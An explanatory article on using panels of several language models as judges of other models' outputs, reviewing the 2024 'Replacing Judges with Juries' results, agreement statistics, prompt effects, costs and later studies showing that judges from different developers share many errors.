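# Panel of LLM Evaluators (PoLL): Replacing a Single Judge Model with a Jury

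## What is a panel of LLM evaluators, and how does it grade an answer?

A Panel of LLM Evaluators (PoLL) is a group of language models that separately grade the same output from another large language model (LLM), with a fixed rule to combine their verdicts into one. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at the AI company Cohere proposed the method in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) as an alternative to a single large grader, which at the time was usually OpenAI's GPT-4. They reported that a panel of three small models agreed with human graders better than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. Many later papers call such a panel a jury.

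### Why free-form answers need a judge

A program can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, but free prose is harder to mark. The older method for question answering is string matching, in which the program checks whether the model's reply contains a reference answer that a person wrote in advance. For example, one question asks when the US president who set the two-term precedent left office, and the reference answer is "March 4, 1797". A model that replies "4 March, 1797" is right, but the program marks it wrong because the characters are in a different order. Verga and colleagues noticed that string matching unfairly penalised Cohere's own Command models, which tend to write dates the Canadian or British way. A middle initial in a name can cause the same failure. Less often, the program accepts a wrong answer. If the reference answer is "Paris", it will accept a reply that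 mentions Paris only to rule it out.

Researchers therefore began to use another language model, called the judge, to grade answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave this practice much of its early support. It compared GPT-4's preferences between chatbot replies with about 3,000 expert votes and 3,000 crowdsourced ones. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

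By 2024 GPT-4 was the default judge, but it was slow and expensive, and there were doubts about its neutrality. Zheng and colleagues had observed GPT-4 giving its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, though GPT-3.5 did not favour itself and they had too little data to say whether the effect was real. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, defines self-preference as a model favouring its own outputs over texts by other models or by people. The definition covers only behaviour, so a model can show self-preference without being able to recognise its own text. Verga and colleagues use the term intra-model bias, and they also worry that a judge may favour related models, for instance that one version of GPT-4 may overrate another.

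### Three ways to set up the grading

A judge can grade one output alone. For example, a researcher might give the judge a summary of a news article and ask for a score from 1 to 5, and the judge might return a 4. Verga and colleagues write this as score = J(a), where J is the judge and a is the output. Apart from the instructions, the score depends entirely on the judge model's standard for good writing, so it can change when a researcher uses a different judge.

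Where a reference answer r exists, the judge can compare the output with it, so that score = J(a, r). The question about the two-term president comes from a prompt that Verga and colleagues gave their judges, and the right verdict is "True". A reference helps most when the judge might get the question wrong itself. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 gradings with the ordinary prompt, but in only 3 when the prompt included a reference solution.

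The judge can also compare two outputs, written as score = J(a, b). Given two travel posts about Hawaii from two models, it picks the better one or declares a tie. The order of the answers can affect the result. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped them, it gave a consistent result only 65% of the time. To correct for this, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Pairwise grading also requires many more comparisons as the number of models grows, since ten models make 45 pairs.

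### Measuring agreement with people

To find out whether a judge is any good, researchers compare its verdicts with those of human graders on the same answers. The obvious measure is the share of answers on which the two agree, but this is misleading when most answers are correct. If people accept 70 out of 100 answers, a judge that accepts everything will agree with them 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

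κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each grader handed out verdicts at random but at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level; negative values are worse than chance. Suppose a judge and a human grade 100 answers as follows:

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 65 | 15 |
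| Judge: incorrect | 5 | 15 |

The judge and the human agree on 80 answers, so pₒ = 0.80. The judge accepts 80% of the answers and the human 70%. By chance, both would accept 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of them and both would reject 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so pₑ = 0.62. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47. For the judge that accepts everything, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.70 and kappa is 0.

Verga and colleagues treat kappa values above 0.6 as moderate agreement and above 0.8 as strong, though they note that opinions vary. By that standard, the judge in the table has less than moderate agreement, even though its raw agreement is 80%. For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

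### How the panel reaches a verdict

A panel works with any of the three set-ups, but uses several judges instead of one, preferably from different model families. A family is a group of models that share a developer and a lineage. Verga and colleagues chose Command R from Cohere, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. All three families included larger models at the time. Command R has 35 billion parameters against 103 billion for Command R+, and Haiku was the smallest Claude 3 model.

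For question answering, every member of the panel gets the same prompt. It contains the question, the model's answer, the reference answer, worked examples with the correct verdicts, and an instruction to ignore differences in date format, missing middle names and alternative spellings. For one group of datasets, Verga and colleagues tried prompts with 8, 10 and 16 examples and kept the one that gave the best average agreement with people across all the judges, so they did not tune the prompt to any one model. Each member answers "True" or "False" without seeing the other members' verdicts.

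A voting function f then pools the verdicts:

score = f({j(a) : j ∈ P})

P is the panel, and j(a) is member j's verdict on output a. Verga and colleagues used two voting functions, one for correct/incorrect verdicts and one for scores.

For correct/incorrect verdicts, 1 means correct and 0 means incorrect. If Command R and Haiku accept an answer and GPT-3.5 rejects it, the verdicts are 1, 1, 0 and the panel accepts. If only Command R accepts it, the verdicts are 1, 0, 0 and the panel rejects.

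The paper calls this rule "max voting", by which it appears to mean a majority vote. Verga and colleagues say they did not use max voting for scores because three judges often fail to produce a "clear majority decision", a reason that only makes sense if the rule looks for a majority. Taking the literal maximum of the verdicts would instead pass any answer that a single member accepted, since the maximum of 1, 0, 0 is 1. With three members and two possible verdicts, a majority vote cannot tie.

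When panel members gave scores from 1 to 5, Verga and colleagues took the mean. They used this method on Chatbot Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts where the judge compares a model's reply with a baseline reply from a version of GPT-4. If the members return 2, 4 and 5, there is no majority, and the panel's score is 11 / 3, or about 3.67. They also tried taking the majority where one existed and the mean otherwise, and this gave the same overall ranking of models.

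Other voting functions, such as the median, are possible, though the choice made little difference in at least one later test. *JudgeBlender* (Rahmani, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) applied the same formula to search results, with three small open models (Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B) rating how relevant a passage is to a query on a four-point scale. It compared plain averaging with majority voting under four different tie-breaking rules. Kappa against human labels was low for all five methods, ranging from 0.250 to 0.262.

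### Why pooling should help

Suppose each of three judges grades 80% of answers correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is wrong only when at least two judges misgrade the same answer, so it is right 89.6% of the time. Averaging scores also reduces the effect of one judge's bias. If GPT-3.5 gives every answer from a GPT model one point too many and the other two judges do not, the panel's mean rises by only a third of a point. Both calculations assume that the judges have different faults. Voting helps much less when judges make the same mistakes, which is why the panel draws them from different developers.

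Verga and colleagues compare using a panel to pooling the judgments of human annotators, whose individual preferences and mistakes partly cancel out. To produce the human labels for two of their datasets, they had three people grade each answer and took the majority grade.

"Replacing Judges with Juries" cites Voorhees (1998), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that tested whether it matters who decides which documents are relevant to a search query. The relevance judgments differed substantially, but rankings of search systems based on different sets of judgments correlated very highly. This result concerns the stability of rankings and does not show that a pooled verdict on a single answer is more accurate.

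### Earlier panels, and judges that debate

*PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023) used several LLM judges before Verga and colleagues did. In its peer rank method, the same models act as contestants and reviewers. Each reviewer compares pairs of answers, and its vote is weighted by how well its own answers do. The calculation starts with equal weights, works out each contestant's win rate, turns the win rates into new weights, and repeats until the weights stop changing. Weak models end up with almost no weight. PoLL is simpler because every member counts equally. It also extended the idea to small judge models and to set-ups other than pairwise comparison.

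Li and colleagues also tested a different method, peer discussion, in which two models review a pair of answers separately, then read each other's reviews and try to reach agreement over several turns. In *ChatEval*, Chan and colleagues (2023) built a team of debating referees and found that the members needed different personas, because giving them all the same role description could make the grading worse. Both papers reported better agreement with people than a single judge achieved.

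When judge models discuss an answer, their final verdicts are no longer separate pieces of evidence. Li and colleagues found that the model leading a discussion was less likely to change its opinion, so the outcome can depend on which model speaks first. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) reports that every type of bias it tested rose sharply after the first round of debate, and further rounds did not undo the increase. The members of a PoLL never communicate, so one member's error cannot spread to the others in this way.

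### Panels in 2026

A panel can be useful when there are too many answers for human experts to grade. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on patient records from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Pairs of specialists agreed on reference diagnoses for 300 cases. Scoring the models' diagnoses for accuracy, differential diagnosis (the alternatives considered at admission), clinical reasoning and patient safety required more than 10,000 evaluations, far too many for the specialists to do themselves.

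A jury of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 graded the diagnoses instead. Each member scored every diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the specialists' reference, without knowing which model had produced the diagnosis, and the final score was the mean of the three. The study's two papers differ on whether the jury also saw the specialists' reasoning. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) explain in the companion paper, *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, that they left the mean unrounded so that disagreement among the members would stay visible.

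The jury scored more strictly than the doctors. Across the four scales, the human panels' average scores ranged from 3.0 to 3.7, while the jury members' ranged from 2.5 to 3.3. Bassett and colleagues therefore fitted a correction for each jury member, using 330 diagnoses that specialists had scored. The correction moved the member's scores onto the doctors' scale without reversing their order.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's benchmark for questions about Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, which uses a majority vote, and credits PoLL for the idea. Experts broke the reference answers to 120 professional questions into 5,414 small claims. GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each judge whether a system's answer states a given claim, and the claim counts if at least two of them judge that it does. The judges do not see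 the original file, because the experts have already checked the claims against it. The third vote often matters, since dropping any one judge and requiring the other two to agree would reproduce the full panel's verdict on only 78% to 89% of claims.

*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to people in crisis, chose the best of 455 three-judge panels by comparing them with the labels of three clinicians on 75 tasks. The chosen panel consisted of Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its kappa with the individual clinicians averaged 0.732, and 0.726 when the selection was tested on held-out tasks. The clinicians' kappa with one another was 0.640, but the panel has an advantage in this comparison because a majority of three averages out noise that remains in a single clinician's labels.

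These panels are rather different from the 2024 original, which used small models partly to save money. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest token prices of the ten models in the Johannesburg study, at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. A jury that includes it costs more than using it as the only judge, so the reason to use such a jury has to be better or less biased grading.

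## Did the panel beat GPT-4 in the original experiments?

The panel agreed with people more than GPT-4 did in all four comparisons that Verga and colleagues published, three on factual questions and one on a chatbot ranking. But the size of its lead over GPT-4 depended heavily on the prompt, and its lead over its own best member was close to zero.

### The datasets and the human graders

The paper counts six datasets, with HotpotQA appearing twice. Five contain factual questions:

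| Dataset | Questions | Answers graded by people | Graders per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Real queries to a web search engine | 688 | 3 |
| TriviaQA | Written by trivia enthusiasts | 316 | 1 |
| HotpotQA, single-hop | Require facts from several documents | 784 | 3 |
| HotpotQA, multi-hop | The same kind, from a different subset | 595 | 1 |
| Bamboogle | 125 questions built to need several web searches | 750 | 1 |

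In the single-hop tests, each model received the question and ten Wikipedia passages that a search system had already found. In the multi-hop tests, the model called a search tool itself, read the top two results, and decided whether to search again or answer.

The graders were Cohere's annotation staff, whose backgrounds included novelists, copy editors and journalists. They saw one anonymised answer at a time, beside the question and the reference answer, and decided whether it contained the meaning of the reference. Verga and colleagues kept the task this narrow so that graders' taste in writing style would matter less. Anonymity also mattered because some of the answers came from Cohere's models.

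For the sixth dataset, Chatbot Arena Hard, Verga and colleagues used Chatbot Arena's public ranking as the human judgment instead of collecting new human labels. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

### Agreement on factual questions

These are the kappas between each judge and the human graders:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA, single-hop | HotpotQA, multi-hop | Bamboogle |
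|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 | 0.773 | 0.762 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.827 | 0.846 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.886 | 0.885 |
| Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.898 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.896 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three single-hop sets, by 0.136, 0.065 and 0.037. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 did worse than plain string matching. The multi-hop tables don't include GPT-4 as a judge, so the claim that the panel beats GPT-4 on factual questions is based only on the single-hop sets.

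Pooling explains only a small part of the panel's lead over GPT-4. Individually, all three small models also beat GPT-4 on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and two did so on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, Haiku alone scored 0.122 higher than GPT-4, and the whole panel scored 0.136 higher.

Compared with its best member on each dataset, the panel wins twice and loses three times:

| Dataset | Best member | Panel's lead over it |
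|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Haiku | +0.014 |
| TriviaQA | Command R | +0.004 |
| HotpotQA, single-hop | Haiku | −0.006 |
| HotpotQA, multi-hop | Command R | −0.015 |
| Bamboogle | Haiku | −0.002 |

These gaps amount to very few answers. Two graders who accept answers at similar rates will agree by chance at least half the time, so a gap of 0.014 in kappa is at most about 0.007 in raw agreement, or about five of the 688 answers. The TriviaQA gap is smaller than a single answer would produce. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4's deficit on Natural Questions is as many as 47 answers. The paper gives no confidence intervals for its kappas, but differences of five answers or fewer are too small to show that the panel is better or worse than its best member.

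Verga and colleagues base their case for the panel on its consistency. No single judge was best on every dataset, and a researcher without human labels cannot know in advance which one will do best on a new dataset. Averaged over the five datasets, the panel's kappa is 0.861, against 0.853 for Haiku, 0.844 for Command R and 0.818 for GPT-3.5. Picking the best member for each dataset with hindsight would give 0.862, almost the same as the panel. But using Haiku throughout would have lowered the average by less than 0.01.

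The appendix also breaks the multi-hop results down by the model that wrote the answers. Of the six models, only Mistral Large came from a developer with no judge on the panel. On its Bamboogle answers, the panel scored 0.872, below Command R and Haiku at 0.936 each but above GPT-3.5 at 0.760. The same pattern appeared on multi-hop HotpotQA, where the panel scored 0.853 and its two better members about 0.895. A majority vote can do worse than two of its three members when the weak member often agrees with whichever of the others is wrong.

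In these breakdowns, Command R and Haiku have identical kappas, to three decimal places, in five of the twelve rows. If they had given identical verdicts in all five rows, the panel's majority would have matched theirs each time, but in four of the rows it does not. The repeated figures may be coincidences or copying errors, so the breakdowns call for some caution.

### The effect of the prompt

GPT-4, the most powerful judge in the test, surprisingly came last at what Verga and colleagues call a fuzzy string matching exercise. They suspected that it reasoned too much and brought in outside knowledge when it only had to compare an answer with a reference.

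One of the worked examples in the paper's prompt shows how outside knowledge could lower a judge's score. The question asks who played Ben Stone's son in *Law & Order*. The reference answer is Michael Moriarty, but Moriarty played Ben Stone himself. A model correctly answered Philip Winchester, which is marked incorrect in the example because it does not match the reference. A judge that knew the series might accept the answer. That would lower its kappa, which in this experiment measures how well a judge follows the reference, even where the reference is wrong.

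Verga and colleagues then tried several prompts for GPT-4 on Natural Questions:

| Prompt | GPT-4's kappa |
|---|---|
| Instruction only, no worked examples | 0.518 |
| Standard prompt with worked examples | 0.627 |
| Standard prompt without the instruction | 0.594 |
| Instruction moved to a separate system message | 0.637 |
| Worked examples formatted as chat turns | 0.561 |
| "Don't overthink" instruction | 0.725 |

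In the last version, the judge is told to ignore real-world accuracy and check only whether the answer contains the meaning of the short reference. The new wording added about 0.07, and small layout changes added another 0.03.

The same prompt had very different effects on the panel's members. Haiku's score rose from 0.749 to 0.757, while Command R's fell from 0.734 to 0.687. GPT-3.5's fell from about 0.73 to 0.509, which pulled the panel's score down to 0.699. With this prompt, GPT-4 beat the panel, and Haiku alone beat both.

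So the panel scores higher under one of the two prompts and GPT-4 under the other. When each uses its better prompt, the panel leads by 0.763 to 0.725. That gap of 0.038 is less than a third of the original 0.136 and amounts to at most about 13 of the 688 answers.

The choice of standard prompts may have favoured the panel. Verga and colleagues drew worked examples from every model family's answers, but they picked the prompt by average agreement across all judges, and three of the four judge models in the single-hop results are on the panel. A prompt that suited those three and hurt GPT-4 could still have had the best average. They optimised a prompt for GPT-4 only on Natural Questions, so the paper doesn't show how much of the panel's smaller leads on TriviaQA and HotpotQA would remain if GPT-4's prompt were optimised for those datasets too. It also doesn't report results for a panel in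 which each member gets the prompt that suits it best.

### The chatbot ranking

On Arena Hard, the judges compared nine models with GPT-4-0314, an older version of GPT-4. The procedure came from *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) by LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then rates the two replies on a five-step scale from much better to much worse. It rates each pair twice, swapping their order the second time, so the 500 prompts produce 1,000 judgments per model. A statistical model turns the judgments into an estimated win rate against the baseline.

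Verga and colleagues measured how well each judge's ranking of the nine models matched the public's, using Kendall's tau (τ). This coefficient looks at every possible pair of models and asks whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs ranked in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Nine models make 36 pairs. The panel's tau was 0.778, or 28/36, which means it put 32 pairs in the right order and 4 in the wrong order. GPT-4's tau was 0.667, or 24/36, with 6 pairs in the wrong order, and Haiku's was 0.722, with 5. The panel therefore ranked two more pairs correctly than GPT-4 did, and about one more than its best members.

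These pairs can be identified from other published scores. The human order below comes from Arena ratings of 26 April 2024 in a table on Hugging Face (2024), GPT-4's order from LMSYS's published scores, and the panel's from the paper's appendix. These orders reproduce both values of tau exactly.

| Model | People | GPT-4 | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2 | 3 | 2 |
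| Command R+ | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4-0314 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Mistral Large | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Command R | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Mistral Medium | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

In five of its six errors, GPT-4 ranks a Cohere model below a model that people liked less. It moves Command R+ from third to sixth and Command R from seventh to last. The panel, which includes Command R as a judge, ranks both exactly where people did. GPT-4 and the panel both put Command R and Mistral Medium in the wrong order, but that error means very little because the two models had the same rounded rating, 1148.

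The panel's close match at the top also involved some luck. It gave Sonnet 57.6, Command R+ 57.1 and Haiku 55.9, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals, so a new set of prompts could easily have reordered them. Its scores covered a narrower range overall, from 41.2 to 68.7, while GPT-4's ran from 17.0 to 82.6.

The human ranking is also a flawed reference, because it reflects votes on everything people ask in Chatbot Arena, while Arena Hard consists mostly of technical problems. A model that people like for casual conversation may be worse at hard programming questions, and a judge that correctly ranked it lower would score worse for departing from the human ranking.

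### Evidence on bias

Verga and colleagues measured a judge's bias on the multi-hop questions by subtracting the accuracy that human graders gave each model from the accuracy that the judge gave it. If the human graders accept 80% of a model's answers and the judge accepts 84%, the judge's error is +4 points.

A judge's errors can change the ranking only if they differ between models. The standard deviation of the errors measures this variation, and it was lowest for the panel (2.2) and highest for GPT-3.5 (6.1). On Bamboogle, models also received their most generous scores when they judged themselves. Only Haiku, Command R and GPT-3.5 both judged and were scored in this test, so it provides no evidence about whether GPT-4 favors its own answers.

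The evidence about GPT-4 as a judge comes from the Arena ranking, where it ranked GPT-4-0314 second and people ranked that model fourth. But GPT-4-0314 was also the baseline, with a fixed score of 50, so its rank depended only on how many other models scored higher. GPT-4 scored only GPT-4 Turbo above 50. The panel also scored Sonnet, Command R+ and Haiku above 50, which put the baseline fifth, one place lower than people ranked it.

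A judge could produce GPT-4's ranking because it favours GPT-4's style or because it is strict about mistakes. LMSYS compared GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as judges and found GPT-4 Turbo much harsher on errors in code and mathematics. The three Claude models gained 11 to 17 points when Opus was the judge, but two unrelated open models, Yi-34B and Starling-7B, gained 22 points or more, so the Claude gains aren't clear evidence of favouritism.

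Seven of the nine ranked models came from the same three families as the panel's members. If each member favoured models from its own family, the three biases would partly cancel out among those seven, and the two Mistral models would rank too low. The ranking doesn't show this pattern, since the panel placed Mistral Large two places too low but Mistral Medium two places too high. However, two models are too few to determine whether the members favoured their own families.

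### Cost and speed

The panel was much cheaper to run than GPT-4 Turbo. Its three members together cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while GPT-4 Turbo cost $10 and $30. GPT-4 Turbo therefore cost 8 times as much for input and 7.1 times as much for output, and the overall ratio for any mix of input and output falls between the two. Grading 10,000 answers with prompts of 2,000 tokens and one-word verdicts would have cost about $25 with the panel and $200 with GPT-4 Turbo.

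The panel saves money only because its members are small. Pooling raises the cost, because three models process every prompt. GPT-3.5 alone cost $0.50 for input and $1.50 for output, as the developer Simon Willison noted in May 2024, which is well under half the price of the panel.

The ratio also went out of date quickly. In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, which it described as matching GPT-4 Turbo on text and reasoning, at $5 for input and $15 for output. That was 4 times the panel's price for input and 3.5 times its price for output. The August version cost $2.50 and $10, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's GPT-4o updates*, or 2 and 2.4 times the panel's prices.

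Verga and colleagues did not measure speed. They expected small models running in parallel to be faster than one large model, which is plausible, but a panel's result is not ready until its slowest model finishes.

### Limits stated in the paper

Verga and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only three grading settings and a limited number of judges and panels. All their published panel results come from the same three members. They did not test mathematics or reasoning, where a judge may not be able to tell whether an answer is right. They say further work is needed to see whether the method carries over.

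The paper also leaves open how to choose panel members for the best quality at a given cost. Its prompt test shows that the choice matters, since the panel with GPT-3.5 on it scored 0.058 below Haiku alone under the "don't overthink" prompt.

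## Do judges from different developers make different mistakes?

Choosing judges from different developers only slightly reduces the overlap in their mistakes. In the tests that measure this directly, two judges from rival companies fail on the same items almost as often as two judges from the same company. Adding judges therefore helps much less than it would if their errors were independent, and most of the panels tested since 2024 do no better than their best member.

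### Condorcet's theorem and effective votes

The argument for pooling votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Under the theorem, if every voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters join and approaches certainty. If three such judges are each right 70% of the time, all three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of items and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. With nine such judges, the majority would be right on 90.1%.

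If three judges err independently and each is right less than half the time, their majority vote is less accurate than a single judge. For example, if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

The gain also disappears if the judges always err on the same items. Three such judges, each right 70% of the time, are also right 70% of the time as a group. Researchers measure the overlap between two judges' errors with a correlation, φ. They mark each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then correlate the two judges' lists. Unrelated errors give φ = 0 and identical errors give φ = 1. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items, both are wrong on 9% of items when their errors are unrelated, and on about 17% when φ = 0.391.

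A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published for surveys in 1965 turns this correlation into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation over all pairs. The number of effective votes is the number of independent votes whose average would be as noisy as that of the k correlated votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ = 0.391 for a panel of nine, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Three judges with the same correlation give 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391) = 1.68. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ, so no number of judges with this correlation would give more than 2.56 effective votes.

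### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli's judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They answered 1,000 questions from each of three language-inference sets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more likely of two explanations for what happened between two events. 100 people had labeled each of these questions, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The judges also picked the better of two replies for 1,000 items from RewardBench.

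Kohli also simulated nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns as the real ones, to measure how much the correlation reduced the panel's performance. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel | Best judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
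| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000, fewer than the 11 ties that an arbitrary rule had settled. On the other three tests it lost by 2.5 to 6.5 points, because weaker judges that shared the same mistakes outvoted the best one. When Kohli dropped the judges one at a time, the panel's accuracy on MNLI rose in six of the nine cases. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro helped most, adding 1.3 points.

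Unanimous verdicts were also wrong more often than they would be if the judges erred independently. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Unanimous verdicts were still more accurate than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

Some of these shared mistakes are debatable. Every judge missed the majority label on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. But the judges also shared a clear tendency to answer "contradiction" wrongly, which accounted for half of the 51 failures, although "contradiction" was the right label for only 16.5% of all items.

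Effective votes on MNLI barely changed, staying between 2.15 and 2.17, when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered effective votes to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### Does mixing families help?

On MNLI, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.437 for the two OpenAI judges and 0.435 for the two Meta judges, while pairs from different families averaged 0.389. By Kish's formula, a panel of three gains about 0.08 of an independent vote from the lower correlation.

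The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different developers: Claude and Gemini (correlation 0.603), GPT-4o and Claude (0.588), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.564). The least similar pair that Kohli names, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, had a correlation of 0.161. So some pairs of judges differ a great deal, but knowing who developed them is little help in predicting which pairs will. A panel made up of the best judge from each of the seven families supplied 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 from an average panel of seven.

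These figures weaken the original argument that judges from different developers will have different faults, although the evidence is limited to two same-family pairs and the difference was larger on RewardBench (0.109). Mixing families may also limit self-preference, which is a separate problem from shared mistakes.

Taking several votes from one model doesn't help much either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B was tested on LLMBar, which measures how well a model judges whether replies follow instructions. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three, and 48.2% with five.

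### How far the nine-judge result reaches

As in the 2024 experiments, the best judge changed from test to test, and Kohli acknowledges that identifying it requires human labels. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel scored 4.5 points higher than a randomly picked member would on average.

Kohli explains the apparent conflict with Verga and colleagues by saying that they compared their panel with the average judge. But Verga and colleagues' tables list every judge on the panel, and the panel's lead over the best one was close to zero there too, so the two studies agree more than Kohli suggests.

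Human annotators do not make fully independent errors either, because their mistakes cluster on ambiguous items. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators would supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three inference sets, about twice as many as the nine models supplied.

All four tests are classification tasks with a short list of permitted answers, and judges' mistakes may overlap less when they score open-ended writing. Most of the panel's members were large, capable models, so the study doesn't test whether small judges can replace a large one.

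### Small judges, with and without a reference

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, which are small models from different developers. They took true statements from a fact-checking dataset, changed a number or a name in each, and asked the judges whether the altered statements were true. The correlation between the judges' misses was 0.402 for numbers and 0.368 for names, similar to the overlap among Kohli's larger models.

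Among the altered numbers that GPT-4o could detect, all three judges accepted 15.9%, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. For altered names, the rate was 3.1%, about 18 times what independent errors would produce. A system that triggers human review only when judges disagree would miss all of these cases.

When Zhou and Lin gave the same judges a trusted reference, unanimous acceptance of false statements fell to zero in both groups. These were easy cases, since the reference directly contradicted the altered detail. On 190 false scientific claims, where the reference was a published abstract, the number of claims that every judge accepted fell from ten to zero. The correlation between the judges' misses fell to 0.108.

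The judges in the original panel saw a reference answer when they graded factual questions, which gave them information they might otherwise all have lacked. The judges in Kohli's nine-judge study had no reference answers, so a panel that grades against references may have fewer shared errors than that study suggests.

### Thirty-two judges, and how to choose among them

Newer models and a much larger panel did not solve the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models from ten developers, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, on the same three inference sets. The panel had only 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes by Kish's formula. Its majority vote beat the best single judge on SNLI (86.5% against 85.3%) but lost to it on MNLI (68.6% against 72.0%) and AlphaNLI (93.0% against 93.5%).

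The number of effective votes depends on what the panel estimates. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third, a researcher may want to recover that spread, not just the most common label. Li, Yu and Li calculated how many randomly drawn human labels would estimate the spread as accurately as the 32 judges did. They got 2.3 on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely raise these numbers.

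Choosing members carefully helped more than adding them. The most accurate individual judges tend to fail on the same items. Li, Yu and Li checked every possible panel of five or seven judges on the three inference sets and on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. In all eight cases, replacing one or two members of the panel made up of the most accurate judges improved both its accuracy and its diversity. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Their diversity measure, based on how varied the members' departures from the human labels are, rose by 25% to 56%.

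On SNLI, for example, a panel of the top five judges had an accuracy of 86.85%. Accuracy rose to 87.10% when Claude Haiku 4.5 (ranked 30th) and DeepSeek V3.2 (last) replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro (first) and Qwen3.8-max (fourth). A weak judge can be useful if it is right on some items that the strong ones miss.

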